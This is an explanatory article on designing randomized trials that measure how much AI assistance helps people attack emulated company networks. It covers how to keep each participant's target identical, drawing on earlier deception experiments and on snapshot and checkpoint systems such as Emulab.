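# Giving every participant the same target network in trials of AI-assisted hacking

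## What an AI uplift trial on an emulated network needs from its target

An AI uplift trial is a randomized experiment that measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers randomly assign participants to a group with AI (the assisted arm) or a group without it (the unassisted arm), give both groups the same task and compare the results. The uplift is the difference in performance between the two arms. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls "uplift" a misnomer because the word suggests an improvement, when the difference can also be zero or negative.

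In a cybersecurity trial, the task may be to break into a company's computer network. Researchers cannot use a real company, so they build a cyber range, an isolated set of machines and networks for people or programs to attack and defend. Governments and AI developers want the results because they help show whether a model enables people to carry out attacks they could not manage alone. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports one such trial, with 157 participants.

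If AI is the only systematic difference between the arms of a trial, then AI explains the difference in their results. Participants vary in skill, but random assignment spreads skilled and unskilled people across both arms. The networks they attack may also differ. If the assisted arm happens to get networks that are easier to break into, the researchers will credit the AI with an advantage that came from the networks.

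### One session

A participant in such a trial might have eight hours to break into the network of an invented company, work out which files are valuable, and copy them out. They start from a machine running Kali Linux, a version of the Linux operating system that comes with security-testing tools. The company's network has about 40 hosts, or individual machines, including web, mail and file servers and the desktop computers of the finance, sales and development departments. Simulated employees browse the web, write emails and copy files all day. Participants randomly assigned to the assisted arm have an AI model in a window on the screen. In the unassisted arm, the window is there but does nothing. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a framework of 33 guidelines, recommends a placeholder of this kind, because otherwise the effect of a better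 screen layout could be mistaken for help from the AI.

Apart from the AI, the scene follows a real series of experiments on how cognitive biases influence hackers. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) describes three of them, each with 19 or 20 skilled attackers who worked for two eight-hour days. Every participant faced the same machines at the same network addresses, according to the first experiment's data sheet, *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) HSR1* (2025), from IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency.

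A convenient way to score an eight-hour session is with a flag, a secret string that the designers place on a host and that the participant submits as proof of having reached it. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on the ranges of the UK government's AI institute, explains that grading then only requires comparing two strings. A single flag shows only whether the participant reached that host, so evaluators who want to see partial progress divide the task into checkpoints.

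Flags usually lie along an attack path, the sequence of steps the designers intend attackers to take to compromise the target. In the invented company, the path might lead from a computer in the sales department to a file server, then to an administrator's account, and then to the finance records. The designers can check that the path is open by scripting a reference attack, a program that follows the steps and collects the flags. A successful run shows that the target can be solved, but it doesn't check the rest of the network, where participants also go. Guarino, Kelle and colleagues, who ran five studies of hackers on a range, point out in *Challenges and Solutions in Using Virtual Testbeds to Study Hacker Cognitive Constraints* (2025) that people with different experience may take different routes into a system, and that researchers have far less control over this than the instructors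 of a training exercise do.

### How operators copy a network

Each of the 40 hosts is a virtual machine, a computer that software simulates, including its processor, disk and network card. A program called a hypervisor runs many virtual machines on one physical server, divides the server's processor time and memory among them, and keeps them apart. A virtual machine's disk is a file, so an operator can copy it like any other file.

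A snapshot is a saved state of a virtual machine that the operator can restore later. In *Guide to Security for Full Virtualization Technologies* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Hoffman, 2011), a snapshot includes the contents of memory, so a restored machine resumes what it was doing when it was saved. Operators also use the word for a save of the disk alone, and a machine restored from one has to boot again. A clone is a separate running copy of a saved machine or network. In the GAMBiT experiments, each participant had an isolated clone of one common baseline, so nobody's actions could affect anyone else's network.

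With infrastructure as code, operators instead write files that describe the machines and their settings, and software builds the network from those files. Two builds from the same files can differ if a supplier has replaced a program with a newer version in between, whereas a snapshot preserves one finished network, including any mistakes in it. Operators can combine the two methods. Guarino and colleagues used Puppet, a tool that configures machines from written descriptions, to help with the first deployment. They then finished and debugged one version of each scenario before cloning it and adapting the clones for their other experimental conditions.

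Whichever method they use, the copies may later develop unplanned differences from one another or from their specification. Any such difference is called drift.

### Three things that "the same target" can mean

A claim that every participant had "the same network" can mean any of three things. Two networks have the same specification if they follow one list of hosts, programs, accounts and deliberate weaknesses. They have the same starting state if everything on their disks and in their memories matches when the session begins, including passwords, running programs and clock readings. They have the same response if the same action has the same result on both, in about the same time. Each of these claims is stronger than the one before it and isn't guaranteed by it.

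Networks built to the same specification can start in different states. Suppose a participant changes an administrator's password on Monday and leaves tools in a shared folder, and the operators forget to restore the network overnight. Tuesday's participant attacks a target whose hosts, programs and planned weaknesses still match the written design, but the planned route through the administrator's account is shut, and the folder holds tools the participant can use. This is carry-over, meaning changes left by one attacker that affect the next attacker's result. Scarfone and colleagues recommend a "fresh" copy of a machine for each software test for much the same reason. Meta's *Autonomous Offensive Cyber Operations*, the instructions for a benchmark in which an AI model attacks one Windows server from one Kali machine, advises evaluators to use each pair of machines only once.

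Leftovers can also predate the first participant. Before their sessions, Guarino and colleagues had to remove traces of their own development work. They emptied logs, deleted browser profiles and in some cases wiped the folder that holds a Linux user's remote-login keys and list of known machines. The contents of that folder would have given an attacker a partial map of the network that the designers hadn't intended to provide.

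Target networks that start in identical states can still respond differently, and comparing their files beforehand would not reveal the difference. Suppose two identical clones of one snapshot run on different physical servers, one with a server to itself and the other sharing a server with eight busy ranges. Two participants, one on each clone, type the same command to search for reachable hosts. The participant on the quiet server gets an answer within a minute. On the crowded server, several hosts reply too late, so the search program lists them as absent and the participant spends the next two hours in another part of the network.

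Of the three, the trial needs the same response. A difference in state does no harm if no participant could notice it and it doesn't change the outcome of any action. Different dates in two log files may well be an example. But 40 hosts allow far too many possible actions for researchers to try them all. They can instead compare specifications line by line, compare saved disks by checksum (a short number computed from a file's contents, which changes if they do), and run the reference attack, which tests responses along one path. These checks give only indirect evidence of how the network will respond when a participant does something nobody planned for.

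### Noise and bias

No two sessions will match perfectly, and differences that fall on participants at random add noise to the result. Suppose a trial has 20 participants, ten in each arm, and four of the 20 clones are sluggish for no reason that anyone has noticed. If researchers assign the clones at random, neither arm has an advantage on average, but one may in any single trial. The four slow clones split evenly between the arms only about 42 per cent of the time, and all four land in the same arm about one time in twelve. These accidents would cancel out over many repetitions, but researchers usually run the trial once. Their estimate is therefore less precise, and they may miss a real effect or see one that is not there. More participants reduce this noise.

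Now suppose that the assisted arm needs an outside connection to the AI provider, so the staff run all of its sessions on a newer, faster server than the unassisted arm uses. The estimate is now biased, because it combines the effect of the AI with the effect of the server, and the results provide no way to separate them. With 2,000 participants instead of 20, the estimate would be just as biased but more precise, which is arguably worse because it would look more trustworthy.

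The two kinds of damage correspond to a division in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. Noise falls under statistical conclusion validity, where the framework lists unreliable measures as a threat. Bias of this kind falls under internal validity, which concerns whether the AI or something else produced the difference between the arms. The framework warns that inconsistent human grading reduces a study's power to detect an effect and can also introduce bias correlated with the experimental condition. A target network can cause the same problems, because the participant's score depends on how the network reacts.

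Faults in the clones can bias the trial even when clones are allocated at random, because participants in one arm may reach a fault more often than those in the other. Suppose the login to the finance server fails in some clones, and these are split equally between the arms. If AI helps participants get as far as that server, the fault will stop more of them in the assisted arm than in the unassisted one, and the trial will understate how much the AI would have helped on a working network.

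A trial can still be fair when every clone shares the same fault. Paskov and colleagues discuss the parallel case of an AI model that its provider updates in the middle of a study. If some participants have the old version while others have the new one, the comparison is compromised. If the change reaches everyone alike, the comparison may still be valid, although it then measures the effect of a changing system. (The versioned "snapshots" they propose as a remedy are of the AI, not of the target.) The same reasoning partly applies to networks. A network that is equally slow for everybody is a harder test but can still be a fair one. But if the network is so broken that nobody in either arm finds a flag, the measured uplift will be zero however useful the AI is.

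Researchers also cannot repeat a spoiled session. Guarino and colleagues stress that a participant who fails once cannot try again, since the earlier exposure may affect the result, and that expert hackers are hard to recruit. A trial therefore tends to lose a participant when a clone breaks, which in a study the size of the GAMBiT experiments is about a twentieth of the data.

### Why a network needs more care than a puzzle

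Many tests of hacking skill use capture-the-flag challenges, which are small puzzles with a flag to find at the end. Ghanem describes the typical challenge as at best a handful of containers on a flat network, where each can connect to all the others. A container packages a program with the files it needs and relies on the machine it runs on for the rest. Operators can delete a container after each attempt and start another from the same package in seconds, which solves most of the problem of giving every participant the same target when the puzzle fits in a single container.

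The hosts on a company network depend on one another. In a Windows domain, central servers called domain controllers manage the accounts and logins for a group of Windows machines. A desktop computer in the domain has to check each login with a controller, so if the desktop is restored perfectly but the controller is still starting up, the login fails. The clues in a well-made range also depend on one another. Ghanem gives the example of a document on one part of the network that leaks information about the layout of another part. If that document is missing from one clone, a host several steps away becomes harder to find, even though the host itself is unchanged.

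The target's clocks also need attention, because passwords and security certificates expire, machines on a network check each other's clocks, and a snapshot keeps the time at which it was taken. Scarfone and colleagues advise operators to synchronize virtual machines to a trusted time server. When daylight saving time changed during Guarino and colleagues' work, some hosts did not adjust their clocks, and part of the data was off by an hour. The error affected the record of the attack, which is a serious problem for researchers who need to know when an attack began and when time ran out.

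The simulated employees in the GAMBiT range generated constant traffic so that an attacker's movements could blend in. Such activity makes two clones diverge as soon as they start running, before any participant acts. An employee may open a file at 10:05 in one clone and at 10:40 in the other, so an attacker waiting for that event in the second clone loses 35 minutes. Unless the designers script the employees to the second, they can promise only that both arms have the same chance of such delays.

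Trial designers could leave out the employees, the domain and the monitoring, which would make the copies much easier to match but less realistic. One of the 16 practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed was designing a cybersecurity study and doubted whether its lab environments were close enough to the real world: "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?"

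## Three hacking experiments that gave each attacker the same network

Researchers have been asking people to attack copies of a network for more than twenty years, mostly to find out whether defenders can deceive attackers. The experiments in this section did not involve AI, but their designers, like those of an uplift trial, wanted to change one thing, in their case a deception, and keep the rest of the network the same for everyone.

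### Disk images reloaded before every run

In experiments published in 2001, Fred Cohen and colleagues had teams of computing students attack a small laboratory network. A deceptive defence steered the attackers towards false targets in some runs and was switched off in others. Five teams, one for each weekday, attempted six four-hour exercises each, for a total of 30 runs. Almost no team could finish an exercise in the time, so the researchers measured how far and how quickly each team progressed.

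They kept complete copies of the attacking and target machines' disks on file servers and reloaded the starting copies before each run. The machines were then "in essence, identical" every time, except for the date and sometimes the time of day. Restoring one machine took about 12 minutes and copying its disk afterwards took another 12, so a run needed roughly an hour of preparation.

An hour is enough to restore five machines. Restoring a network of 50, one machine after another, would take ten hours, more than twice as long as the session. Saving the state of all 50 afterwards would take another ten hours. Operators could restore several machines at once, until the file servers or the cables became the bottleneck. Today they would use snapshots of virtual machines instead.

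Identical disks do not help if the original contains a mistake. In one run, a configuration error stopped the team from making progress for more than an hour. The researchers worked around it while the run continued, and later subtracted the lost time from all the team's subsequent times. The published results list one such adjustment, of an hour and 45 minutes, for a Tuesday team that was attacking without the deception.

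The day before, a team facing the deception had taken 2 hours 7 minutes to reach the first genuine step of the same exercise, and the researchers attributed about an hour and a half of that to the deception. The Tuesday team reached this step after 2 hours 30 minutes. The fault accounted for 1 hour 45 minutes of that, a longer delay than the deception had caused, so the corrected time was 45 minutes. Without the correction, the team that was not deceived would have looked slower than the deceived one.

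Subtracting the lost time did not give the Tuesday team any longer to work, however. If the run ended after four hours as planned, the team had only 2 hours 15 minutes of usable time. On Wednesday, another team without the deception reached a fifth step at 2 hours 45 minutes, when the Tuesday team would already have run out of time. The adjusted times therefore allow a fair comparison of how quickly the two teams reached the earlier steps, but not of how far they got. The Tuesday team tried the exercise twice more and never reached the fifth step, so the lost time may not have affected how far it got, but a trial that gives each participant a single session would not provide that evidence.

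The subtraction also assumes that the stoppage did not change the team. People who are stuck for that long may become tired or discouraged, use the time to think, or learn something from the repair. Cohen and colleagues repaired several faults during runs, with an observer in the room who knew how the network worked. The attackers several times suspected the observer of altering the experiment. In an uplift trial, if a server starts working again after staff visit, attackers have a strong hint that the server matters.

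The design had another weakness that reloading disks could not fix. To keep the comparison steady, the researchers always gave the deception to the Thursday team and never to the Tuesday team. If the Thursday students were less able, the deception would look more effective than it was. The other three teams had it in only some exercises, which helps, and the researchers reshuffled the teams halfway through. Conditions in the attackers' room also varied. On some days the air conditioning was off and the temperature rose above 80 degrees Fahrenheit (27 Celsius).

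### Tularosa: 50 hosts for each attacker

*The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019) describes a much larger experiment on deception. More than 130 professional red teamers, people whom organizations pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, spent two days attacking simulated company networks. Each worked alone on a separate network of 50 hosts, half running Windows and half Linux, with a Windows domain of 130 user accounts. Staff had used some of these accounts while building the network, so that the logs looked authentic.

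The researchers varied two things on the first day. Some participants had 50 decoys on the network in addition to the 50 real hosts. A decoy answers a scan almost as a real machine would, but nobody can log in to it or break into it. Some participants read an extra sentence in their instructions warning that there might be deception on the network. This gave four conditions, one for each combination of decoys and warning. Apart from the decoys, the designers made the versions of the network as similar as they could, and everyone in a given condition received an identical copy.

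All participants also had the same laptop with Kali Linux and an offline library of 65 gigabytes of further tools. They could ask in advance for any publicly available program, and the staff installed it for everybody. The same supervisors ran the sessions and read from a script.

Every copy of the network had its own time server, which kept its machines' clocks synchronized and which participants were not allowed to attack. But participants also had a second laptop for web searches and notes, which took its time from the internet, and most wore wristbands that recorded their heart rate using another clock. Ferguson-Walter (2020) explains in her doctoral dissertation, *An Empirical Assessment of the Effectiveness of Deception for Cyber Defense*, that the team matched up the clocks by filming the screens with a phone app that stamps the time on the video.

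The designers also scattered the hosts' addresses at random within a block of about 250. They presumably did this once for each version of the network, not afresh for each participant, since the copies in each condition were identical. An attacker who works through the addresses in order will meet a weak host early or late depending on the shuffle, so using the same shuffle for everyone prevents it from giving some participants an easier start than others. However, it also makes the results depend on one particular arrangement.

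The results give some idea of how sensitive attackers are to differences between networks. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) found that participants whose network included fifty decoys, which nobody could break into, directed commands at about 23 real machines on average, compared with 32 for participants without decoys. Those with decoys also sent a quarter less data to the real machines.

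The 2019 paper describes no procedure for resetting the networks, either between the two days or between one group of participants and the next. Participants kept the same environment through the morning and afternoon, then got a new variation of it on the second day. Ferguson-Walter counts 139 networks, in three configurations, and the 2021 paper counts 139 participants. These numbers are consistent with each person getting a new network, in which case nothing carried over from one attacker to the next. But we can't tell from them whether the second day's variation was a fresh copy or a rearrangement of the first day's network. If it was a rearrangement, participants could have found traces of their own activity from the first day.

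Participants' memories are another source of carry-over, one that even a perfect reset from a snapshot can't remove. One red teamer heard the warning about deception on the first day, when there were no decoys. This person still doubted the hosts on the second day and, instead of pursuing the assigned task, "decided to focus on trying to identify legitimate hosts if any".

### Whole sessions in one condition

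The Tularosa participants came in sessions of up to ten people, who sat in cubicles in one room. Where possible, Ferguson-Walter and colleagues put everyone in a session in the same condition, because staff gave some participants the warning about deception aloud, and in a mixed room people who were not supposed to hear it might have done so. An uplift trial has a similar problem if people without AI sit next to people with it.

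But participants in the same session share a date, a room, a supervisor and perhaps a set of overloaded servers, as well as a condition. If the servers run slowly on a day when all ten participants have decoys, their poor results will count as evidence that decoys work. If the researchers had assigned the ten people individually, the slow servers would have hurt all four conditions about equally on average.

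The effects of bad days could average out over many sessions, but Tularosa had only 17. If everyone in each session had been assigned to the same condition, each of the four conditions would have had only about four sessions, regardless of the number of participants. The researchers mixed conditions in some sessions to balance the numbers, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The statistical tests in the 2021 analysis also compare individual participants as though those who shared a room were independent of one another.

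An accident can also make a whole session unusable. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues excluded all five participants in the first session because of problems with data collection, and all ten in another session that started late, which left less time for the task. They also excluded one person who did not meet the selection criteria, leaving 123 of the original 139 participants. If the ten people in the late session were all in the same condition, that condition lost about a quarter of its participants.

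Running small sessions also stretched the study to 14 months, a drawback Ferguson-Walter acknowledges. The network could stay the same for that long, but people keep publishing new ways to exploit old weaknesses. The researchers had deliberately left several hosts unpatched against EternalBlue, a well-publicized attack on Windows file sharing. The tools on the attack laptop were fixed, but participants could search the web on the second laptop, so later participants could read material published after the first sessions. A fixed target therefore tends to get easier to attack over time. This only adds noise if early and late sessions were spread evenly across the conditions, but if one condition's sessions fell mostly towards the end, the later dates would give its participants an advantage that could be mistaken for an effect of the condition.

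The rules also changed during the experiment. On the first day, a participant connected the attack laptop to a wireless hotspot to download more tools. Staff then rewrote the briefing to forbid it.

The second day of the experiment partly guards against such problems. Participants who had started with neither decoys nor a warning now got decoys, while the other three groups had none. All four groups had a day's practice and moved to a new variation of the network. Ferguson-Walter reports that frustration rose in the group that gained decoys and fell in the others. Practice alone can hardly explain this difference, and neither can the new network if all the groups got the same variation.

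### GAMBiT: the treatment changed with the date

The GAMBiT experiments of 2024 and 2025 also gave each attacker an isolated clone of the network, but they lack a comparison of this kind. Their treatment was a set of triggers, which were files, accounts and commands that the researchers planted on the network to provoke particular errors of judgement. One trigger was a note with login details that offered a quick way in but a higher risk of detection. Another was a command that unexpectedly ended the attacker's session. A rational attacker would then stop and reconsider instead of stubbornly running the command again.

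The first experiment ran from July to September 2024 with 19 participants and seven triggers, according to IARPA's *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) EXP1*, the data sheet that accompanies the results. The second, which served as the control, ran from November 2024 to January 2025 with 20 participants and no triggers. The third ran in February and March 2025 with revised triggers. IARPA's *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiment 3* lists 25 triggers and 22 participants, while Beltz and colleagues report 20 participants.

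Within each experiment, the clones came from one baseline. But testing whether the triggers worked requires comparing experiments, and other things changed between them too. Beltz and colleagues mention refinements to the scenario. They also recorded network traffic at more points in the second experiment than in the first, and added detection rules and sensors in the third. Extra recording can slow a network down, though it may be harmless.

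The questionnaires changed too. IARPA's *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiment 2* lists hourly questions about reasoning and mood, which the first experiment had not asked. Answering them takes time away from the attack and may lead people to reflect on their decisions, but the triggers were meant to catch people deciding without much reflection. Any difference in attackers' behavior between the two experiments could come from the missing triggers or the new questions.

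The third experiment kept the hourly questions, so it is a better comparison for the second, the control experiment. But the two had different participants and ran at different times. The control experiment spanned the winter holidays, and its midpoint was about ten weeks before that of the third. Beltz and colleagues describe no random assignment between the two. IARPA reports that more skilled attackers made more progress, so if the control experiment happened to have three or four more experts among its 20 participants, the triggers would seem to have held people back even if they had no effect.

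IARPA nevertheless finds "strong confirmatory evidence" that the triggers distract attackers. The share of attack techniques aimed at the machine associated with the login-details trigger was four times as large in the trigger group as in the control group, and it is hard to see why a different season or mix of recruits would draw attackers to that one machine. IARPA also reports that the trigger group made less progress on its objectives overall. This is much weaker evidence, because less skilled recruits or a slightly harder scenario would have had the same result.

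The data sheets are inconsistent about which networks contained the triggers. An earlier data sheet for the second experiment, IARPA's *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) HSR2*, lists seven triggers on the network that was supposed to have none. The same sentence appears in the first experiment's sheet, so it may have been copied, and the later version of the second experiment's sheet omits it. The third experiment's sheet compares the control group with an "Exp 2 Trigger group". Perhaps the project originally treated the second and third datasets as two halves of one experiment, which would explain most of the contradictions. The inventories of each host that Beltz and colleagues released with the data may settle the matter, and a saved copy of each baseline network certainly would.

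The researchers could have avoided the main problem without new technology. Every participant already had a separate clone, so they could have prepared one baseline with triggers and one without, and randomly assigned each new arrival to one of them over the same months. They used what they had learned from the first two experiments to improve the triggers for the third, which may be why they ran the experiments one at a time. Although this was a sensible way to develop the triggers, it was a poor way to measure their effect. An uplift trial would repeat the mistake if it ran the unassisted arm in the autumn, while staff were still arranging access to the AI system, and the assisted arm in the spring.

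### What the records can settle

An experiment can keep its network constant without being able to show afterwards that it did. The three projects differ a good deal in how well they can show this.

| | 2001 deception experiments | Tularosa | GAMBiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held constant | Disks of target and attack machines; four-hour runs | Hosts, weaknesses and tools within a condition; six and a half hours of attacking a day | Baseline and addresses within an experiment; starting machine; two eight-hour days |
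| Let vary | Day, time and room temperature; tools that attackers brought along | Session and date over 14 months; what participants found on the web | Surveys, sensors and scenario details between experiments; timing of simulated employees' activity |
| Recorded about the attackers | Observer's notes; individual and team questionnaires | Keystrokes, network traffic, screen video, chat messages, heart rate | Keystrokes, command histories, network traffic, notes, surveys |
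| Recorded about the targets | Disk images before and after each run | Alerts from the decoys, but no data from the individual hosts | Network traffic and intrusion alerts |

The oldest and smallest of the three experiments has the best record of its targets. Cohen and colleagues copied the disks before and after each run, so they could later check for a mistake in a target or for something an attacker had broken. The later projects collected far more data, but nearly all of it describes the attacker. Ferguson-Walter states that the Tularosa team collected no data from the individual hosts. In GAMBiT, the keystrokes and command histories come from the participant's starting machine, and the researchers observed the other hosts only through the network.

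The gap matters when a participant fails at something that should have worked. One Tularosa red teamer reported that hosts seemed to have a weakness that would "disappear, only to reappear later" when the participant tried to use it, and took this as a sign of deception. Ferguson-Walter classifies the remark as confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret events to fit existing beliefs. She may be right, since the decoys could not make a weakness come and go, but a service that crashed and restarted would look much the same to an attacker. The recorded traffic might show that the service had stopped answering, but not why.

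Another participant attacked a machine at 10:16 and reported that it appeared to have crashed. It was back by 10:25, and a second attempt seemed to crash it again. The participant said they would not try again, but did so at 12:19 with the same result. Ferguson-Walter sees this as wasting more effort on an attack because of the effort already spent. The episode also leaves it unclear whether the targets were equal, since the attack might have been equally unreliable on every copy of the machine, or there might have been something wrong with this one.

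Researchers also cannot rely on participants to report a faulty copy. One red teamer, who had heard the warning but whose network had no decoys, wrote that it was "filled with deception" and that most of the day had gone on false trails. Another, who had received no warning but whose network had decoys, insisted that several machines had been vulnerable to attacks that failed. Such complaints may come from a broken network, one working as intended, or the participant's expectations.

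Tularosa's scoring made such questions harder to answer. The researchers used no flags, partly because flags found only on real hosts would have revealed the decoys, and partly because hunting for flags changes what attackers try to do. Instead, they had to reconstruct each person's progress from keystrokes, traffic and text that software extracted from the screen recordings. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues removed 16 additional participants from one analysis because the recording had captured too few of their keystrokes. Flags would have measured progress more crudely, but they would also have made it easier to spot faults in a copy of the network. If nobody collects a particular flag from one copy, while others collect it easily from theirs, the operators know to inspect that part of the copy.

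### Realism and repeatability

The researchers had used a real company network in earlier pilot studies, but the Tularosa team decided against asking its red teamers to attack one. In the dissertation, under the heading "Realism versus Repeatability", Ferguson-Walter explains that different participants had to meet the same machines, connections and weaknesses, and that nobody could guarantee an equally difficult starting target for each of them on a working network. Real employees add to the problem because they may open a way in for one attacker but not for the next.

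The researchers believe this decision kept them from finding an effect they had expected. They had predicted that the warning about deception would hold attackers back even on a network without decoys, but it made no statistically significant difference to performance. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suggest that the simulated network had too few of the oddities that fill a real one, such as forgotten machines and employees who ignore the rules. An attacker who expects deception can misread any of these as a sign of it.

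The explanation is plausible, and the pilot studies on the working network gave it some support. But the researchers proposed it after seeing the results, and they would have seen the same results if the warning had little effect. Testing the explanation would require randomly assigning attackers to two simulated networks, one tidy and one untidy.

Such a test is possible because realism and repeatability conflict only partly. Much of the mess on a company network is static. Designers can put old accounts, badly named folders and a neglected server into the baseline once, and every copy will contain them, just as every Tularosa participant could find log entries that the staff had left behind. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues recommend something similar for future studies that do not use a real network. Designers cannot so easily copy people who keep working during the attack.

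In an uplift trial, the mess may change how much an AI system helps, as well as how hard the task is. The system could be especially useful for sorting through 40 untidy hosts, because it can read files and logs much faster than a person. It could also follow false leads that an experienced attacker would recognize as junk. Either way, the uplift researchers measure on a tidy network may differ from what attackers would get on a real one, even if every participant gets an identical copy.

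## Saving and restoring a whole running network: Emulab, Crate and the UK institute's ranges

Copying the disks of a network where simulated employees are at work captures only part of its state. A full copy also needs the hosts' open programs, their connections to one another, and any messages in transit between machines. To start every participant from the same moment, operators must either save all of this or shut the network down and boot every copy afresh.

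### What a snapshot stores

A virtual machine can start in three ways, as Everspaugh, Zhai and colleagues explain in *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG*. It can boot from its own disk and keep any changes, boot from a fixed image and discard any changes at shutdown, or resume from a full snapshot, which includes its memory.

To take a full snapshot, the hypervisor stops the virtual processor between two instructions. It saves the processor's registers, which hold the numbers it is working on and its place in the program. It also saves the memory and the state of virtual devices such as the network card, and preserves the contents of the disk at that instant. To restore the machine, the hypervisor loads everything back and the processor continues with the next instruction, so an email that an employee had half written is still on the screen.

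When a machine is restored from a disk-only snapshot, it boots, its programs start one by one, and the simulated employees log in again. This can change how hard the target is to attack. For example, if the attack path depends on an administrator being logged in to a computer in the sales department, a full snapshot can start every session with the administrator already logged in. After a fresh boot, the attacker can't use that path until the simulated administrator logs in.

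Booting also adds some randomness. Forty hosts that start together don't always become ready in the same order, and a program that starts before the server it depends on may stop trying to connect. Operators who save memory as well as disks can wait until everything works before taking the snapshot.

### Disks that share a base

Copying every disk in full for every participant would be slow and expensive, so operators use copy-on-write disks, in which many machines read from one shared base and each stores only its own changes. *Transparent Checkpoints of Closed Distributed Systems in Emulab* (Burtsev, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2009) describes a three-layer version built for Emulab, a public testbed where researchers assemble experimental networks.

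The bottom layer is a "golden image" that never changes. The middle layer holds changes from earlier sessions, and everything written during the current session goes to the top layer. To read data, the storage software checks the top layer first, then the middle layer and finally the golden image. Operators can return the disk to its state at the start of the session by discarding the top layer, without copying anything back.

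A trial might give each of 20 participants a network of 40 hosts, each with a 40 GB disk. Full copies would need 20 × 40 × 40 GB, or 32 terabytes. With copy-on write, the operators store the 40 base disks once, which takes 1.6 terabytes. If each of the 800 clones changes 2 GB, the changes take another 1.6 terabytes. The total is 3.2 terabytes, a tenth of what full copies would need.

The reduction is smaller if the hosts write a lot, even if they delete the files afterwards. The storage software works only with numbered blocks and has no record of which ones the operating system has stopped using. Burtsev and colleagues compiled the Linux kernel on an Emulab host and then deleted the results, which left 490 MB of changes to save. Adding software to recognize the freed blocks cut this to 36 MB.

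Proxmox, a widely used platform for running virtual machines, can make both kinds of copy. *Virtualization*, a set of course slides from Utah Tech, describes a linked clone as quick to make and sharing its base disk, and a full clone as independent. If the shared base is damaged, every linked clone has the same damage.

Shared disks don't reduce the memory that running machines need. If each of the 800 hosts has 8 GB of memory, running them all at once takes 6.4 terabytes, twice the disk space in the example. Researchers may therefore have to test participants in batches or put more hosts on each server than it can comfortably handle.

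### Hosts saved at different moments

Suppose the operators save the sales computer at 10:00:00 and the file server at 10:00:05, and an employee logs in to the server from the sales computer at 10:00:03. When the two machines resume, the server has an open session for the employee, but the sales computer is back in its state from before the login and has no matching connection. If the server allows only one session per account, it will refuse the employee's next login until the old session expires.

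Saving the machines in the opposite order doesn't help. The sales computer then has an open session that the server has no record of, and its next file request fails.

Burtsev and colleagues call a set of saved states consistent if the system could reach it in a correct run without failures. Neither of these pairs is consistent. A message can still be travelling when the states are saved, because this happens all the time in networks. If the sales computer has sent the password and the server has not yet received it, the saved states are consistent as long as the message is saved too.

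A contradiction in the baseline appears in every clone, so at first it favours neither arm of a trial. But the clones may recover from it differently. In one clone, a program may try again after a second and succeed, while in another the same program tries slightly too early and then stops trying. When the participants start, the file server may therefore be connected to the sales department in some clones but not in others.

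The simplest remedy is to shut down all the hosts before saving their disks, so that no sessions are open and no messages are in transit. The operators then have to boot the hosts again before every trial session. Emulab's designers wanted to save the network while it was running.

### Emulab's coordinated checkpoint

Emulab assigned physical machines to an experiment and took them back when the experimenter had finished or seemed to be idle. The experiment then lost everything in the machines' memory and on their disks. Burtsev and colleagues developed a way to save a snapshot of the whole experiment, called a checkpoint, and resume from it later. They also wanted the software inside the experiment to run as though it had not been interrupted.

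First, the hosts have to pause at the same time. They synchronize their clocks over a separate control network, which under ideal conditions keeps each clock within about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second) of the correct time. Every host then receives an instruction to pause at a set time, far enough ahead for the message to reach them all. If the instruction were to pause immediately, the hosts would pause at slightly different times, because some would receive and process it later than others.

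The checkpoint must also account for packets in transit. Emulab imitates long or slow connections with delay nodes, machines that sit between two hosts and hold each packet for a set time. Most packets in transit are therefore waiting in a delay node, and the checkpoint saves its queues. The receiving host logs the few packets that are on a cable and processes them after the pause. Many such packets would be a problem, because delivering them all at once would create a burst of traffic that never occurred, and delivering them slowly would hold up new packets.

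The last part is hiding the pause. Burtsev and colleagues added what they call a temporal firewall to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. It stops all ordinary programs and freezes every clock and timer they can read, while a few parts of the kernel keep running to complete the save. When all the hosts have finished, they resume together. Their clocks continue from the moment of the pause, so a program set to wait 30 seconds for an answer still has its remaining seconds.

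The team tested how much of the pause remained visible by taking a checkpoint every five seconds while test programs ran.

| Test | Between checkpoints | Around a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| A loop that takes 20 milliseconds per turn | 97 per cent of turns within 28 microseconds of the expected time | Off by up to 80 microseconds |
| A calculation that takes 237 milliseconds | 90 per cent of runs within 9 milliseconds of the average without checkpoints | Off by up to 27 milliseconds |
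| A continuous stream of data between two hosts | A packet every 18 microseconds on average | Gaps of 5,801, 816, 399 and 330 microseconds at the first four checkpoints |

The longest gap, just under six milliseconds, was hundreds of times the usual interval between packets, but it didn't make the sender retransmit anything. In another test, three hosts downloaded a large file from a fourth. Each checkpoint slowed the downloads slightly but had no lasting effect.

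A person typing commands would not notice disturbances of this size, but the largest test had four hosts, and each virtual machine had only 256 MB of memory. A Windows domain of 40 hosts has many more connections that can go wrong, and its operators can't modify the Windows kernel the way Burtsev and colleagues modified the Linux kernel. The *VNsnap Tech Report* (2009) describes a system that suits a Windows network better because it saves a whole virtual network from outside and works with unmodified operating systems.

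An uplift trial needs less than Emulab provides. Operators save the baseline once, before any participant arrives, so the pause does not affect participants. They mainly need the saved states to be consistent and the hosts to resume together.

Hiding the pause becomes useful when staff save a network that somebody is already attacking. In a two-day session like those of the GAMBiT experiments, staff could save each participant's network in the evening, use the servers for other work overnight and restore the network the next morning. Its clocks would be hours behind real time. Burtsev and colleagues translate the times in messages to and from Emulab's own services, but they say no general solution exists for connections to the outside world. An AI provider's server, for example, would keep running while the network was paused.

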